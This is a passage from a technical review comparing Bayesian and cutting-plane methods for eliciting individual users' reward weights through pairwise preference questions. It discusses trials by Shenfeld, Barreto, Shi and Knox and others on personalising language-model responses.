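Shenfeld and colleagues describe these figures in one place as measuring how well the reward predicts choices and in another as win rates over unpersonalised responses. On either reading, 50% means no benefit. The simulated users were also unusually easy to identify. Each had two traits from seven opposing pairs, which allows only 84 types, and seven exact answers are in principle enough to tell them apart.

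The trial with real people is more informative. Twenty-eight volunteers each made 15 comparisons, which the program used to personalise responses from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the personalised response to the original 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Fifteen answers are therefore enough to be useful, but the trial had no group that was asked random questions, so it can't show how much the choice of questions contributed.

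Barreto and colleagues fitted each user's weights to between 10 and 50 comparisons from a dataset, rather than choosing questions adaptively. With ten comparisons per user, their model predicted about 70% of the choices of 500 simulated users. These users were harder to identify because each one liked or disliked each of 13 hidden features, which allows 8,192 types. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten examples in their prompts, did no better than chance. Both models are old, so newer ones may well do better.

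### How this differs from a survey

The features of a text come from a neural network and can leave out what a user cares about, whereas a market researcher knows a camera's features, such as a zoom lens. Barreto and colleagues tested features from an ordinary reward model, trained without distinguishing between people. Fitting individual weights to these features worked no better than using one reward for everybody, so the features had lost whatever people disagreed about. They also prove an error bound that falls to zero only if the training data includes more people, not just more comparisons from each person. Shenfeld and colleagues had to rely mostly on language models to simulate users, because few public datasets contain several people's judgements of the same pair of responses.

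Missing features are a particular danger for methods that maintain a feasible set. Suppose a user picks the funnier of two responses, and the features measure only length and formality. A cutting-plane method would permanently rule out some weights on length and formality because of that choice. With a response model, later answers could outweigh the choice as if it were a mistake, unless the funnier response was always the shorter one.

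The options also have to be generated. This gives the questioner more freedom than choosing from a fixed catalogue, but a language model can only approximate the requested features, and a robot's path has to obey the laws of physics. The resulting query may therefore cut the set of possible weights in a different place than planned.

Finally, chatbot users will answer few questions. Locating a unit-length vector of six weights to within 0.05 requires 19 two-way answers, even without mistakes, so 15 are too few. More features require more answers. On one dataset, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit from using more than six features, even with 40 answers per user.

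### Which approach dominates

Probabilistic methods dominate. A statistical review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), lists Fisher information, posterior variance and expected information gain as criteria for choosing questions, and all three depend on a response model. In robotics, *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses a posterior over linear weights, while *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) extends information gain to neural networks, which have many more parameters.

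Recent work on language models follows the same pattern. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticises earlier methods for reducing each user to a single weight vector, and keeps a distribution instead. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) asks users directly about criteria instead of showing them pairs of texts, and chooses the criteria by information gain. *VISTA* (2026) picks the questions most informative about the answers it needs to predict, and stops when the best remaining question offers less than a set fraction of the information the first one did.

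A few researchers have tried feasible sets. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) treats each comparison as a cut through the possible reward parameters and also addresses false answers. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) combines cuts with a weighted sample of weight vectors, a combination much like the one from 2017.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) contains the purest cutting-plane proposal, and describes existing ways of choosing questions as "typically Bayesian or unspecified altogether". Its method cuts the feasible set of weights at the analytic centre or the related volumetric centre, with a stated bound of order n log(n/ε) questions for n weights. The bound is taken from Atkinson and Vaidya's work on a search problem that differs from preference elicitation, so it probably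 limits the volume of the feasible set and not the error in the weights. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict, but this also hides mistakes, and the paper has no method for handling wrong answers.

Shi and Knox report no experiments, and Wilde and colleagues didn't test the feasible-set version of their regret method. No trial seems to have asked the same users of a language model to answer both a cutting-plane and a Bayesian questionnaire, as the wine buyers answered both an adaptive and a fixed one.
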